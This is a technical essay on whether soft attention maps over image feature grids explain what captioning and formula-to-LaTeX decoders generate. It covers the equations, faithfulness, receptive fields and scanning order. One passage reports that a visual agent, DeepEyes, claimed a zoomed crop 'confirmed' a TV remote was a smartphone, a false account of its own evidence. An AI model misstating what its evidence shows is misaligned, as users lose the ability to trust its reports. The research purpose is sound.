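# Soft attention weights as explanations: what attention maps over image feature grids reveal about generated sequences

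## How a decoder attends to an image while it writes

Image captioning means producing a sentence that describes a picture. Related tasks include transcribing a photographed line of text and converting an image of a formula into LaTeX. Neural networks for these tasks usually consist of an encoder, which turns the image into numbers, and a decoder, which generates the output one token (a word, character or LaTeX symbol) at a time. Many also have an attention mechanism. Before the decoder generates each token, this mechanism assigns a weight to each part of the encoded image and gives the decoder the weighted average of the parts. An attention map shows the weights for one token as a heatmap over the image. Many people read these maps as showing where the network looks and why it generated the output it did.

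*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) introduced the captioning network that popularized reading attention maps as explanations. It adapted its attention mechanism from *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which introduced the mechanism so that a translation network would not have to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector. The 2015 captioning network is small and old by present standards, but its equations fit on a page, so it is a good example for showing what an attention weight is.

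### From image to feature grid

The encoder is a convolutional network, a stack of layers that each slide small filters over the output of the layer below. Xu and colleagues used a 19-layer network from Oxford, already trained to classify photographs, and left it unchanged. It takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Four pooling steps between layers each halve the width and height, producing a feature grid of 14 × 14 positions with a vector of 512 numbers at each. One position together with its vector is a cell, so the decoder has 196 cells.

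Most earlier neural captioning systems used a single vector from the top of the network, which has no separate positions for attention to weight. Xu and colleagues used a lower layer because its vectors still correspond to parts of the image. However, each vector's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it, is larger than one square of the grid.

### One step of the decoder

The decoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a hidden state from step to step as a memory of the words and image features it has processed so far. Before the first word, two small networks compute its starting memory from the average of all 196 cell vectors. The decoder therefore has a summary of the entire image before it computes any attention weights, and no attention map shows that summary.

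Call the cell vectors a₁ to a₁₉₆ and the hidden state after the previous step hₜ₋₁. To write word number t, the decoder first scores every cell with a small learned network f:

eₜᵢ = f(aᵢ, hₜ₋₁)

A softmax then turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

αₜᵢ = exp(eₜᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₜₖ)

The weighted sum of the cell vectors is the context vector:

zₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ aᵢ

In the full model, a learned gate also scales this vector as a whole. The LSTM computes its new hidden state hₜ from the previous word, the old hidden state and the context vector zₜ. An output layer then uses the previous word, hₜ and zₜ to compute a score, called a logit, for every word in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The decoder picks a likely word and repeats the process for the next one.

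The network computes the attention weights for step t before it chooses word t. A figure that pairs the word "bird" with a heatmap therefore shows weights computed before the network had chosen "bird". Even the previous word does not directly affect these weights, since it enters the LSTM only in the update after the weighting. Xu and colleagues stress that where the network attends next depends on the words already generated, which is true with a lag of one word.

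As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose an image has three cells, each represented by a vector of two numbers. The first number is high for feathers and the second is high for water. The scoring network gives the three cells scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Cell | Vector | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight × vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bird) | (4, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (2.66, 0) |
| 2 (wingtip over water) | (1, 3) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0.24, 0.73) |
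| 3 (water) | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0.18) |
| Sum | | | 11.11 | 1.00 | about (2.9, 0.9) |

The context vector is about (2.9, 0.9), which is not the vector of any cell. If the vocabulary holds only "bird" and "water", and their logits are the two numbers of the context vector, "bird" gets a probability of 0.88. This toy case leaves out the previous word and the hidden state, which also affect the logits. If the sentence so far is "a bird flying over a body of", they might add 3 to the logit of "water". Its probability then rises to 0.73, although the attention weights are the same and two thirds of the weight is still on the bird.

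### A penalty that spreads the weights

Nothing in the equations obliges the decoder to use the whole picture, and Xu and colleagues wanted it to. Alongside the usual training objective, which rewards giving high probability to the human-written caption, they added a penalty on the weights:

λ Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ αₜᵢ)²

The inner sum is the total weight that cell i receives over the whole caption, and the penalty pushes each total towards one. Most cells cannot reach one. The weights at each step sum to one, so in a nine-word caption the totals for 196 cells add up to nine, an average of about 0.05. For a caption of C words over L cells, the penalty expands to λ(L − 2C + S), where S is the sum of the squared totals. Since L and C are fixed, the penalty falls only when the totals become more even.

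Xu and colleagues found that the term improved their scores and, in their judgment, made the captions more descriptive. It also makes attention maps harder to interpret. Some of the weight on empty sky may be there because training penalized the network for ignoring the sky, whether or not the sky helped predict the word.

### Blending all cells or reading one

Besides the soft attention described so far, Xu and colleagues trained a version with hard attention, which computes the weights in the same way but uses them as probabilities to draw one cell at random. That cell's vector alone becomes the context vector. They therefore interpret αₜᵢ under hard attention as the probability that position i is the right place to focus for the next word. Under soft attention, they interpret it as the relative importance of position i in the blend, which is narrower than its importance for the word.

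Hard and soft attention can give different predictions even when their weights are identical. In the toy case (leaving out the 3 extra points for "water"), a hard decoder gives "bird" a probability of 0.98 if it draws the bird cell and 0.12 if it draws either of the others. The average over draws is 0.69, compared with 0.88 for the soft blend. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) explains that a true alignment model averages the predictions made from each position, while soft attention averages the features at those positions and makes a single prediction from the result. The two results match when all the weight is on one cell; otherwise, the gap depends on how nonlinear the prediction is between positions.

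"Where the model looks" therefore describes hard attention much better than soft attention. At each step, hard attention takes the context vector from one of the 196 cells, while soft attention mixes all of them, and the map shows each cell's share of the mixture. Mixing can be useful in itself. Bahdanau and colleagues give the example of translating "the man" into French as "l'homme". The right form of the article depends on the noun after it, so a decoder that could read only "the" would have to guess.

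Soft attention, the less literal version, became the standard one mostly because it is easier to train. Every operation in it is smooth, so ordinary backpropagation reaches the scoring network. In hard attention, a random draw blocks backpropagation, so training relies on a reinforcement-learning estimate of the gradient. This estimate is so noisy that Xu and colleagues used several tricks to stabilize it, including switching to the soft blend half of the time during training.

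Even if an attention map showed exactly where a model looked, it might not explain what the model wrote. Some current systems answer questions about very large photographs by viewing a shrunken copy and then calling a tool that crops one region from the original. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one such agent, DeepEyes, on a street photo of a woman holding up a TV remote. The agent zoomed in on the whole remote and wrote that the crop confirmed it was a smartphone. When the researchers gave it the same crop in a fresh conversation, it answered "TV remote". The record of where the agent looked was correct, but its first answer seems to have come from something other than the crop, presumably an expectation about what people in that pose usually hold.

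On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with several human captions each, the 2015 model by Xu and colleagues scored 24.3 with soft attention and 25.0 with hard attention on BLEU-4, a measure of how many short word sequences a caption shares with the human ones. They reported these results as state of the art. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) lists 33.4 for a later run of the same design and 43.8 for BLIP-2, a model from 2023. BLEU-4 then stopped being informative. LLaVA-1.5 scores 8.3 when it writes at its natural length of about 50 words, largely because the reference captions are short. *CapArena* (2025), which used comparisons by human judges, found that the leading models matched or surpassed people at detailed captioning.

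### What researchers read from the maps

Xu and colleagues use the maps partly to align words with image regions. Their figures underline a word in the caption and brighten the region of the image that had the most weight when the decoder produced it. They conclude that the learned alignments agree very strongly with human intuition. They also point out that their model can attend to things that are not objects, whereas earlier systems needed an object detector to propose regions. Bahdanau and colleagues had already interpreted attention weights in translation similarly, taking larger weights to mark the source words that mattered more for a target word.

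The other use of attention maps is to find the cause of mistakes. Xu and colleagues print wrong captions beside their maps and suggest that a reader can get an intuition from the maps for why the network erred. This use assumes much more than alignment does, because the bright region must have led to the wrong word.

Later researchers added a third, which is to locate objects without training the network on their positions. Singh (2018), in *Teaching Machines to Code*, trained a network of the same basic design to turn images of formulas into LaTeX. The training data contained images and markup but no boxes around the symbols, yet the maps pinpoint individual symbols as the decoder writes them, moving through the formula in reading order. On a grid of 4 by 34 cells, most of the weight falls within a few cells of a single peak. Singh remarks that soft attention this sharp approaches hard attention,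 so the worry about mixtures applies less here than in captioning.

### Plausible and faithful

Xu and colleagues support their two uses with example images in which the bright patch falls where a person would expect it. These examples show that the maps are plausible, which means that they look right to a person. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers keep confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing explanation that is wrong about how the program reached its prediction would leave the judge worse off than a clumsy one.

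In another of their hypothetical examples, a heatmap highlights random content words whenever the system's answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. A map can therefore be useful without being faithful. Human approval doesn't show that a map is faithful either, because people can't judge whether it reflects the computation unless they already understand the computation, in which case they wouldn't need the map.

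Attention maps are more prone to this confusion than most explanations because the weights are real quantities inside the network and determine the context vector. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing, and that a heatmap is also a claim, namely that some parts of the input mattered more to the output than others. They expect no explanation to be faithful everywhere, and would rather ask how faithful it is for a particular model and particular inputs. How to measure that is still unsettled. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, the available tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

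Plausibility is easier to measure, and the old design does well on it. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) retrained a captioning network of this type, with a newer encoder and again 196 cells, and compared its maps with the eye movements of 49 people describing the same 200 images. The maps reached about 89% of the agreement between people, but that agreement is itself low, since two people's gaze patterns correlate only at about 0.25. The maps were also diffuse, and they changed less than human gaze did when the task changed. Christian and colleagues averaged each map over the whole caption, so the 89% figure doesn't measure whether the network attends to the right region at each word. Comparing maps with human gaze also can't show what the network's output depended on.

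The three uses place different requirements on an attention map. To locate a symbol, the map only has to be bright where the symbol is, and anyone can check this against hand-drawn boxes, regardless of how much the cell affected the output. Explaining a mistake requires a faithful map, because one that is merely plausible may lead whoever is repairing the network to look in the wrong place. Alignment is ambiguous because "this word goes with this region" can mean that the two match or that the region led to the word, and the 2015 figures fit both readings.

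## What area of the image one cell of a heatmap covers

Each weight in an attention map corresponds to one square of the image, but the cell it applies to has a receptive field larger than that square. How much larger depends on the encoder, and for the 2015 captioning network the exact size can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### From 196 weights to a heatmap

Before encoding a photograph, Xu and colleagues resize it so that its shorter side is 256 pixels and cut a 224 × 224 square from the middle. For a 640 × 480 photograph, that square contains 57% of the area. No cell covers the rest, so stretching the map over the full photograph would put most of the weights in the wrong place.

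To draw the 196 weights for a word, Xu and colleagues enlarge the 14 × 14 array by a factor of 16, which undoes the four halvings in the encoder, and then blur the result with a Gaussian filter. The finished map has 50,176 pixels, or 256 for each weight. The enlargement gives each weight a square 16 pixels wide. The square's position is justified because it has the same centre as the region that affects the cell, but its width is only the distance between neighbouring cells, not the width of that region.

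Blurring a heatmap adds shape that is not in the attention weights. *caption.py*, a tutorial script that adapts its drawing routine from the code of Xu and colleagues, enlarges the weights by a factor of 24 and blurs them with a standard deviation of 8 pixels, a third of a cell. If one cell has all the weight, the cells next to it appear at nearly a fifth of its brightness although their weight is zero, and the square becomes a round glow. The glow's outline comes from the filter, even if it happens to fit a head or a ball. If two adjacent cells have equal weights, the brightest point falls on the border between them, which suggests a precision that a 14 × 14 grid does not have. The script has an option to switch off the blur, but the resizing function it then calls still interpolates between cells by default.

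The script leaves the colour scale to the plotting library, which by default paints the lowest value in each map black and the highest white. If the network spread its attention evenly, every cell would have a weight of 0.0051. A map whose weights run from 0.0050 to 0.0052 still spans black to white, as does a map with 0.9 on one cell. Readers therefore can't use brightness to compare weights between words, and a nearly uniform set of weights can look sharply focused.

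All of this is easy to fix by drawing plain squares, using one colour scale for the whole caption and printing the largest weight beside each map. The width of the squares is harder to fix because the encoder determines it.

### Adding up the layers

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, introduced the 19-layer network, known as VGG-19, that Xu and colleagues used as their encoder. Its sixteen convolutional layers all use 3 × 3 filters that move one position at a time. Its pooling steps keep the largest value in each 2 × 2 block and move two positions at a time. (The three remaining layers come after the feature grid, and the captioning network doesn't use them.)

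A filter that spans k positions widens the receptive field by (k − 1) × s pixels, where s is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer below. Convolutions leave s unchanged here, and each pooling step doubles it. The receptive field starts at one pixel and grows as follows.

| Layers | Filter width k | Distance s | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
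| 2 convolutions | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Pooling | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 convolutions | 3 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 convolutions | 3 | 4 | 32 | 48 |
| Pooling | 2 | 4 | 4 | 52 |
| 4 convolutions | 3 | 8 | 64 | 116 |
| Pooling | 2 | 8 | 8 | 124 |
| 4 convolutions | 3 | 16 | 128 | 252 |

The last row is the layer that supplies the 196 cells. Each cell's square on the map is 16 pixels wide, but its receptive field is 252 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel image. The receptive fields of the four cells in the middle of the grid cover the whole image. A corner cell's receptive field lies largely outside the image, where the network fills in zeros, but the part inside is a square 134 pixels wide, or 36% of the image. Changing one pixel in the middle of the image can change all 196 vectors.

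Xu and colleagues note that the cells' receptive fields are "highly overlapping". Two adjacent cells share 94% of their receptive fields. A bright square over empty water beside a boat may therefore represent a high weight on a vector that encodes the boat.

### Most of the influence comes from near the centre

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked how much each pixel in a cell's receptive field matters. They measured influence by the partial derivative of the cell's value with respect to the pixel, which is how much the value changes when the pixel changes a little. They use the term effective receptive field for the pixels whose influence is not negligible. (Simonyan and Zisserman use the same term for the full field that the table adds up.)

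Pixels in the receptive field influence the cell unevenly because those near the centre have more routes to it than those at the edge. For example, three stacked 3 × 3 convolutions have a receptive field 7 pixels wide. Along one dimension, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the cell. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. If all filter weights are equal, each pixel's influence is proportional to its number of routes.

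As layers are added, the profile approaches a Gaussian bell curve. For n layers with filters of width k, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). This grows with the square root of n, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to n, so the share of the field that matters shrinks as 1/√n. Luo and colleagues derive the same shape for random filter weights.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for VGG-19. Each layer adds (k² − 1)s²/12 to the variance, and the layers in the table add up to about 924, which is a standard deviation of 30 pixels. On this estimate, 91% of the influence on a central cell comes from a square 122 pixels wide, and only about 4% comes from the 16-pixel square that marks the cell on the map. The exact figures are not reliable, because the estimate assumes equal filter weights and average pooling, and the real network has neither.

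Measurements on trained networks give similar results. Luo and colleagues trained a network to label street scenes pixel by pixel. Like the captioning encoder, it halves the image's width and height four times. Its full receptive field is 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after. On a grid with 16-pixel spacing, 150 pixels is the width of more than nine squares.

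A cell over the boat therefore depends more on the boat than a cell in the far corner does, and Luo and colleagues conclude that deep layers keep more local information than people had thought. But an effective field several squares wide is still too wide to separate a bird's beak from its eye. The Gaussian profile is also an average over many inputs. In any one image, some units output zero and block the routes that pass through them, so an object off to one side may affect a cell more than whatever lies at the centre of its field. Neighbouring cells also share much of their input, so their vectors may be similar, which would make their attention weights partly interchangeable.

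### Two encoders for formulas

The cells in Singh's network for turning formulas into LaTeX are much more local, mainly because a larger encoder didn't work. Singh first used the output of a 16-layer relative of VGG-19 and could not get a BLEU score above 40%. When that encoder was trained together with the rest of the network, the network learned nothing. An encoder with five convolutions, each followed by pooling, solved the problem. By the same calculation as before, its cells lie 32 pixels apart in an image 1,088 pixels wide, and each has a receptive field 94 pixels wide, or about three squares across.

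Singh argues that such cells make the maps interpretable. The decoder can use only the regions highlighted so far and its starting memory, and removing that memory lowers the BLEU score by less than one point. I find this mostly convincing, with two reservations.

Singh defines the highlighted region as every cell with a weight above zero. A softmax gives every cell some weight, so by this definition the region is the whole image, although most of the weight falls on a few cells. In the captioning network, a cell's score depends on that cell's own vector and the hidden state, whereas Singh's scoring network takes in all the cells at once because training stalled otherwise. The weight a cell receives therefore depends on the entire formula, even though the cell's content is local.

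Singh also trained a version that joins the four cells in each column into one tall strip. It reached the same BLEU score of 89%, but its maps were blurrier and could not separate a numerator from a denominator. The area of a cell can therefore change a lot without affecting accuracy.

Deng, Kanervisto and colleagues (2017), in *Image-to-Markup Generation with Coarse-to-Fine Attention*, left out fully connected layers to keep the features local for attention, but then ran a recurrent network over each row of the grid in both directions. Before this step, a cell's receptive field is 62 pixels wide and 54 high. Afterwards it is as wide as the image, because each new vector depends on every cell in its row. Many of their images are only 32 or 64 pixels high, so the field can include nearly the whole formula.

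Adding the row network raised the share of generated formulas that matched the original image exactly when rendered from 53.5% to 77.5%. Singh's model, which uses local cells, had a slightly higher BLEU score than this model but fewer exact matches, on somewhat different data, so it is unclear how much a model needs to mix information across cells to generate formulas accurately.

In the example Deng and colleagues published, the attention maps still follow the symbols. Presumably the recurrent network's output at each position depends mostly on the input there, but nothing in the design requires this. The same is true of the translation network that image attention came from. As Singh points out, its encoder also runs over the input in both directions, so the weight on a word always applied to a vector that could depend on the whole sentence.

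### Patches in vision transformers

Many current vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take image tokens as input, use a vision transformer as their image encoder. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of these models, the encoder cuts the image into patches that don't overlap and refines their vectors by self-attention. In self-attention, each patch's vector takes in a weighted blend of the vectors of all patches. A single such layer extends every receptive field to the whole image, so calculating the receptive field layer by layer gives the same area for every cell. Experiments are needed to determine whether a token still represents its own patch.

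Many of the experiments use LLaVA-1.5, an open model whose encoder, CLIP, divides an image of 336 × 336 pixels into 24 × 24 patches. *BtsPruner* (2026) traces attention inside this encoder for one example image. At layer 9, patches mostly exchange information with nearby or visually related ones. By layer 17, the patches attend mostly to the same few positions, and one token has become a summary of the image while others keep local detail. This is only one image, but it shows that tokens on the same grid can hold different kinds of information.

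Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, tested many more images. Between the encoder and the language model, they replaced every token that overlapped an object with an average image token, then asked the model to list the objects in the picture. If information about an object stayed entirely in its own patches, the model could name the object only by guessing from the surroundings.

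| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Random tokens, similar number | 56.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% |
| Object without its outermost tokens | 55.3% | 65.5% | 81.9% |
| Whole object | 19.4% | 31.4% | 33.2% |
| Whole object and one ring around it | 11.3% | 15.1% | 23.7% |

Most of the information the models need to name an object is therefore in the tokens over it, but some is probably elsewhere. The models still name the object in 19% to 33% of cases when all its tokens are removed, and removing one more ring of tokens lowers this further. Guessing from the scene may explain some of the remaining cases, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues excluded objects that the models still reported after software had painted them out of the photograph. The third row shows that the tokens along an object's edge, many of which are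 partly background, are nearly enough to name it.

InternVL-3.5 merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, so each token covers a square 28 pixels wide. It also splits a large image into tiles, encodes each tile separately and adds a small copy of the whole image. The encoder mixes information only within each tile, but every part of the image has tokens in two views, its tile and the small copy. Replacing an object's tokens in only one view lowered naming by less than 10 points, while replacing them in both lowered it by 50, so a heatmap of one view leaves out much of what the model can use.

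Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that about 40% of the image tokens entering the language model hold nothing specific to the image, and so nothing about their patch, though some of them attract a lot of attention. The other 60% can be very informative. When Fan and colleagues fitted an object or a piece of text into a single patch, that patch's token often encoded several properties together, such as identity, colour and shape.

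How much information a token contains about its surroundings also depends on how the encoder was trained. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) rebuilt scenes from patch tokens and found that tokens from DINOv2, another vision transformer, contain more context than tokens from CLIP. It also states that convolutional encoders provide no such context, which is hard to reconcile with a 252-pixel receptive field.

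Information from different patches can continue to mix after the encoder. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that image tokens may lose the content of their patches as they pass through the language model, and proposes extra training to prevent it. A heatmap of attention from a late layer may therefore place a token's weight on its original patch even though the token no longer describes that patch.

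### When a weight on a cell is a weight on a place

The widths below are in pixels of the image that the encoder receives.

| Encoder | Square on the map | Region that can affect one cell |
|---|---|---|
| Five convolutions, for formulas | 32 | 94 × 94 |
| VGG-19, for captions | 16 | 252 × 252, cut off at the image edge |
| Convolutions and row network, for formulas | 8 | Full width × 54 |
| CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 | 14 | Whole image |
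| InternVL-3.5 | 28 | Whole tile, 448 × 448 |

Of these encoders, only Singh's guarantees that a weight on a cell is a weight on a small part of the image, though that part is still about three squares wide. With VGG-19, the weight applies to an area around the square that is perhaps half as wide as the image, which is enough to tell a bird on the left from a boat on the right. The row network guarantees only the weight's vertical position. A vision transformer's design guarantees only which image or tile the weight applies to, so linking it to a smaller area requires tests of the particular model. The tests so far support that link better for all the tokens over an object together than for any single token.

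## Why attention moves left to right and top to bottom

In Singh's formula network, each cell's weight applies to a small part of the image, so the weights can be followed across the image from one token to the next. On the 4 × 34 grid, the bright patch of one to four neighbouring cells moves from left to right and up and down. In the version with a single row of 34 tall strips, it moves only from left to right. Singh writes that the model scans the text "just like a person would read it".

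Singh centres every formula in a white image of fixed size, so a short formula has wide blank margins. The weights fall on these margins only at the first step and at the last, when the decoder writes the end-of-sequence token. Singh finds this intuitive, because the decoder has to determine where the text begins and ends. That may be right for the first step, since centring puts the left edge of each formula in a different place. At the last step the decoder has no symbols left to write, but the weights still have to fall somewhere in the image.

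Singh gives example maps as evidence that the maps can be used to locate symbols, but leaves measuring their accuracy to future work. Singh also did not compare the scan with the eye movements of people reading formulas.

Attention may move left to right and top to bottom because the LaTeX the network learned from lists the symbols in that order. This explanation is simpler than the one suggested by the comparison with a human reader, which is that the network has learned a way of reading.

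### The training text sets the order

At each step, training rewards the decoder for giving a high probability to the next token of the target markup. If that token is "b", the decoder needs information that distinguishes "b" from other symbols. In a network with local cells, this information is in the cells over the "b".

The derivative of the training objective makes this precise. Let log P be the log-probability of the target text, and let g be its gradient with respect to the context vector zₜ. For the soft attention of the captioning network, without its gate and its penalty on the weights, the effect of cell i's score at step t is:

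∂ log P / ∂eₜᵢ = αₜᵢ g · (aᵢ − zₜ)

Training raises a cell's score if moving the context vector towards that cell's vector would make the target text more likely, and lowers it if the move would make the text less likely. The cell's position and the previous step's weights don't appear in the expression, so they can matter only through the cell vectors and the hidden state.

In the earlier toy example, the three cells held a bird, a wingtip over water, and water. If the target word is "bird", the expression gives +0.16, −0.12 and −0.04 for the three scores. If the target word is "water", it gives −1.18, +0.86 and +0.32. Changing the target word reverses the sign of all three values, even though the image and the weights stay the same.

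Training on many formulas moves the weights to wherever the evidence for the next token is, in whatever order the training text lists the tokens. The equations don't require the weights to move in step with the output, so a decoder could read several symbols at once, hold them in its hidden state and write them out later. The maps suggest that Singh's decoder mostly reads each symbol just before writing it. They show an alignment between tokens and places in the image, and the order of the places follows from the order of the tokens.

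The same image can come from markup in different orders, such as `x_i^2` and `x^2_i`. Deng and colleagues wrote a script that parses each formula and rewrites it in a standard form, with subscripts and superscripts in a fixed order, and Singh used the same script. In the sample formula that Singh prints, the subscript comes first. Attention weights that follow this order have to move from bottom to top at each symbol that has both. If the script put superscripts first, the weights would have to move from top to bottom instead.

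A standard order also makes the text easier to predict. Singh reports about 25% higher accuracy with it. Deng and colleagues found that it raised the BLEU score against standardized markup from 74.0 to 87.7, but the share of formulas that exactly matched the original image rose only from 74.5% to 77.5%. Presumably a network trained on mixed conventions still recognizes the symbols but can't predict which convention the reference uses.

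Singh's results also rule out a training penalty as a source of the sweep across the formula. A decoder trained with the penalty that Xu and colleagues used might sweep across the image partly because doing so reduces the penalty. Singh left this penalty out of the main models because some cells are blank while others hold a symbol with several subscripts and superscripts, which takes many more tokens to write.

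Deng and colleagues tested a system that does assume a left-to-right order. It used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a text recognition method that outputs symbols in the order they appear along the image. Its formulas matched the original image 7.6% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the attention model. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to the ordering assumption, but CTC also predicts each symbol without using the symbols it has already output, so the ordering may not explain the whole gap.

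### A fraction, token by token

The LaTeX order of `\frac{a+b}{c}` differs from the order of a scan of the image. In the image, a, + and b are side by side above a bar, and c is below the bar, under the plus sign. The table numbers the columns from the left and the rows from the top.

| Step | Token | Ink | Column | Row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `\frac` | the bar | 2 (its middle) | 2 |
| 2 | `{` | none | | |
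| 3 | `a` | a | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | `+` | + | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | `b` | b | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | `}` | none | | |
| 7 | `{` | none | | |
| 8 | `c` | c | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | `}` | none | | |

A column-by-column scan would reach c before b. Weights that follow the markup start at the bar, jump back to a, move right to b, and then move back left and down to c. Over a long formula, these detours are short compared with the overall movement to the right, so the map still looks like a left-to-right scan.

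The up-and-down movement depends on the shape of the grid. On a one-row grid, the weights can only appear to move horizontally, whatever the decoder is doing, so the maps don't show most of the detour. The plus sign, the middle of the bar and c all lie in the same vertical strip, so steps 1, 4 and 8 could have identical maps. Singh expected the single row to make alignment easier because the weights would need to move in only one dimension, but accuracy was about the same.

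Even the horizontal movement is coarse. Singh's sample formula has 145 tokens and the grid has 34 columns, so the decoder writes more than four tokens per column on average, and the weights can hardly move during many of those steps.

### Where the weights go when there is no ink

Four of the nine tokens in the fraction are braces, which don't appear in the rendered image. The softmax still produces attention weights that sum to 1 for each brace.

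*Pattern Generation Strategies for Improving Recognition of Handwritten Mathematical Expressions* (Le, Indurkhya and Nakagawa, 2019) found that the maps are dark red on visible symbols and lighter for braces. The weights sum to one in both cases, so a lighter map presumably means the weight is spread over more cells. *Improving Attention-Based Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition with Scale Augmentation and Drop Attention* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes the decoder as "distracted" at such tokens. The paper explains that the recurrent decoder has learned a language model of LaTeX, so after a `^` or `_` it can write the opening brace without using the features it attends to.

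The derivative above supports this explanation. If an opening brace is almost certain whatever the context vector is, g is close to zero unless later tokens depend on that context vector. Training then hardly constrains the attention weights at that step. LaTeX has many such steps. Deng and colleagues trained a language model on the markup alone, and it reached a perplexity of 5.2, which means it was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. With the image, the perplexity fell to 1.1.

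Attention at closing braces should differ from attention at opening braces. After `\frac{a+b`, the next token could be a closing brace or another symbol in the numerator, and the decoder can only tell which from the image. It would need to check the space to the right of b, so the weights at a closing brace could be informative even though the brace has no ink. Le and colleagues report lighter maps for both kinds of brace but don't compare them.

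Spatial commands such as `^` have no ink either, but they depend on the layout. *A GRU-based Encoder-Decoder Approach with Attention for Online Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition* (2017) studied a decoder whose input is the path of the pen. When the decoder outputs a superscript command, the weight falls on the end of the base symbol and the start of the exponent, whose relative position shows that the exponent is raised. For vertically stacked symbols, the weight falls on the operator between them, which in a fraction would be the bar. When the decoder outputs the end-of-sequence token, the weight falls on both the end and the start of the input. A person reading the formula would have no obvious reason to return to its first stroke then.

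Published pictures of the scan can leave out the steps that generate structural tokens. Deng and colleagues trace the path of attention through an example formula but plot only the other tokens, so the path looks more like reading than the full sequence of weights would.

### Reversing the targets

If the order in which attention moves comes from the training text, then a decoder trained on the same images with the text in a different order should move its attention in that new order. Attention should still move from left to right if the movement comes from a bias in the network itself.

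In *Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition via Attention Aggregation based Bi-directional Mutual Learning*, Bian, Qin and colleagues (2021) ran part of this test for a different purpose. They trained one decoder on ordinary LaTeX and another on the same LaTeX with its tokens reversed, hoping that each could learn from the other. When trained separately, the ordinary decoder got 50.6% of 986 handwritten test formulas completely right, and the reversed decoder got 49.2%. The network learned reversed LaTeX almost as well as ordinary LaTeX, even though reversed LaTeX is not valid markup and no person would read it.

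Each decoder was also more accurate on the symbols it wrote first. The ordinary decoder got the first five symbols right in 72.2% of formulas and the last five in 67.1%. For the reversed decoder, which writes the last symbols first, the figures were 67.0% and 71.2%. To get those last symbols right, it must already have information about the right-hand end of the formula when it starts. Bian and colleagues also print attention maps of a formula decoded in both directions and report that attention accurately locates the current position. They use these maps as illustrations and don't measure how attention moves over the test set.

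*Bidirectional Trained Tree-Structured Decoder for Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reverses the order differently. Its decoder writes a formula as a tree of symbols and spatial relations, and mirroring the tree gives a valid layout read from the right. The decoders for the original and mirrored trees produced different attention maps over the same feature grid, although both wrote the formula correctly. This is again only an example, but it shows that the maps depend on the decoder's task as well as on the image.

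To test the idea properly, one would need to measure scanning. A simple way is to compute the centre of the weights at each step,

x̄ₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the column of cell i, and then the rank correlation ρ between the step number and x̄ₜ. It is 1 if the centre always moves right, −1 if it always moves left, and near 0 if there is no trend. The same calculation with rows measures downward movement.

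The next table shows the values for a decoder that tracks the fraction perfectly, counting only the five steps that produce visible marks. The second notation, `{a+b \over c}`, uses an older TeX command to draw the same fraction. For the mirrored tree, the numerator is still assumed to come before the denominator.

| Target text | Order of the ink | ρ, left to right | ρ, top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
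| `\frac{a+b}{c}` | bar, a, +, b, c | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| `{a+b \over c}` | a, +, b, bar, c | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| `\frac` reversed | c, b, +, a, bar | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Mirrored tree | bar, b, +, a, c | −0.45 | 0.22 |

Attention would seem to follow a strong top-to-bottom order with `\over` and only a weak one with `\frac`, although the image is the same. The table also shows that perfect tracking can give a correlation well below 1, so the measured ρ needs to be compared with the ρ for the symbols' true positions. If the measured ρ is lower, the decoder's attention could have stopped tracking the symbols.

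Ranks also don't measure distance. If the weights are almost uniform and their centre drifts from column 17.0 to column 17.1 over the whole formula, ρ can still be 1. Anyone using the measure should therefore report how far the centre moves and treat tokens without ink separately.

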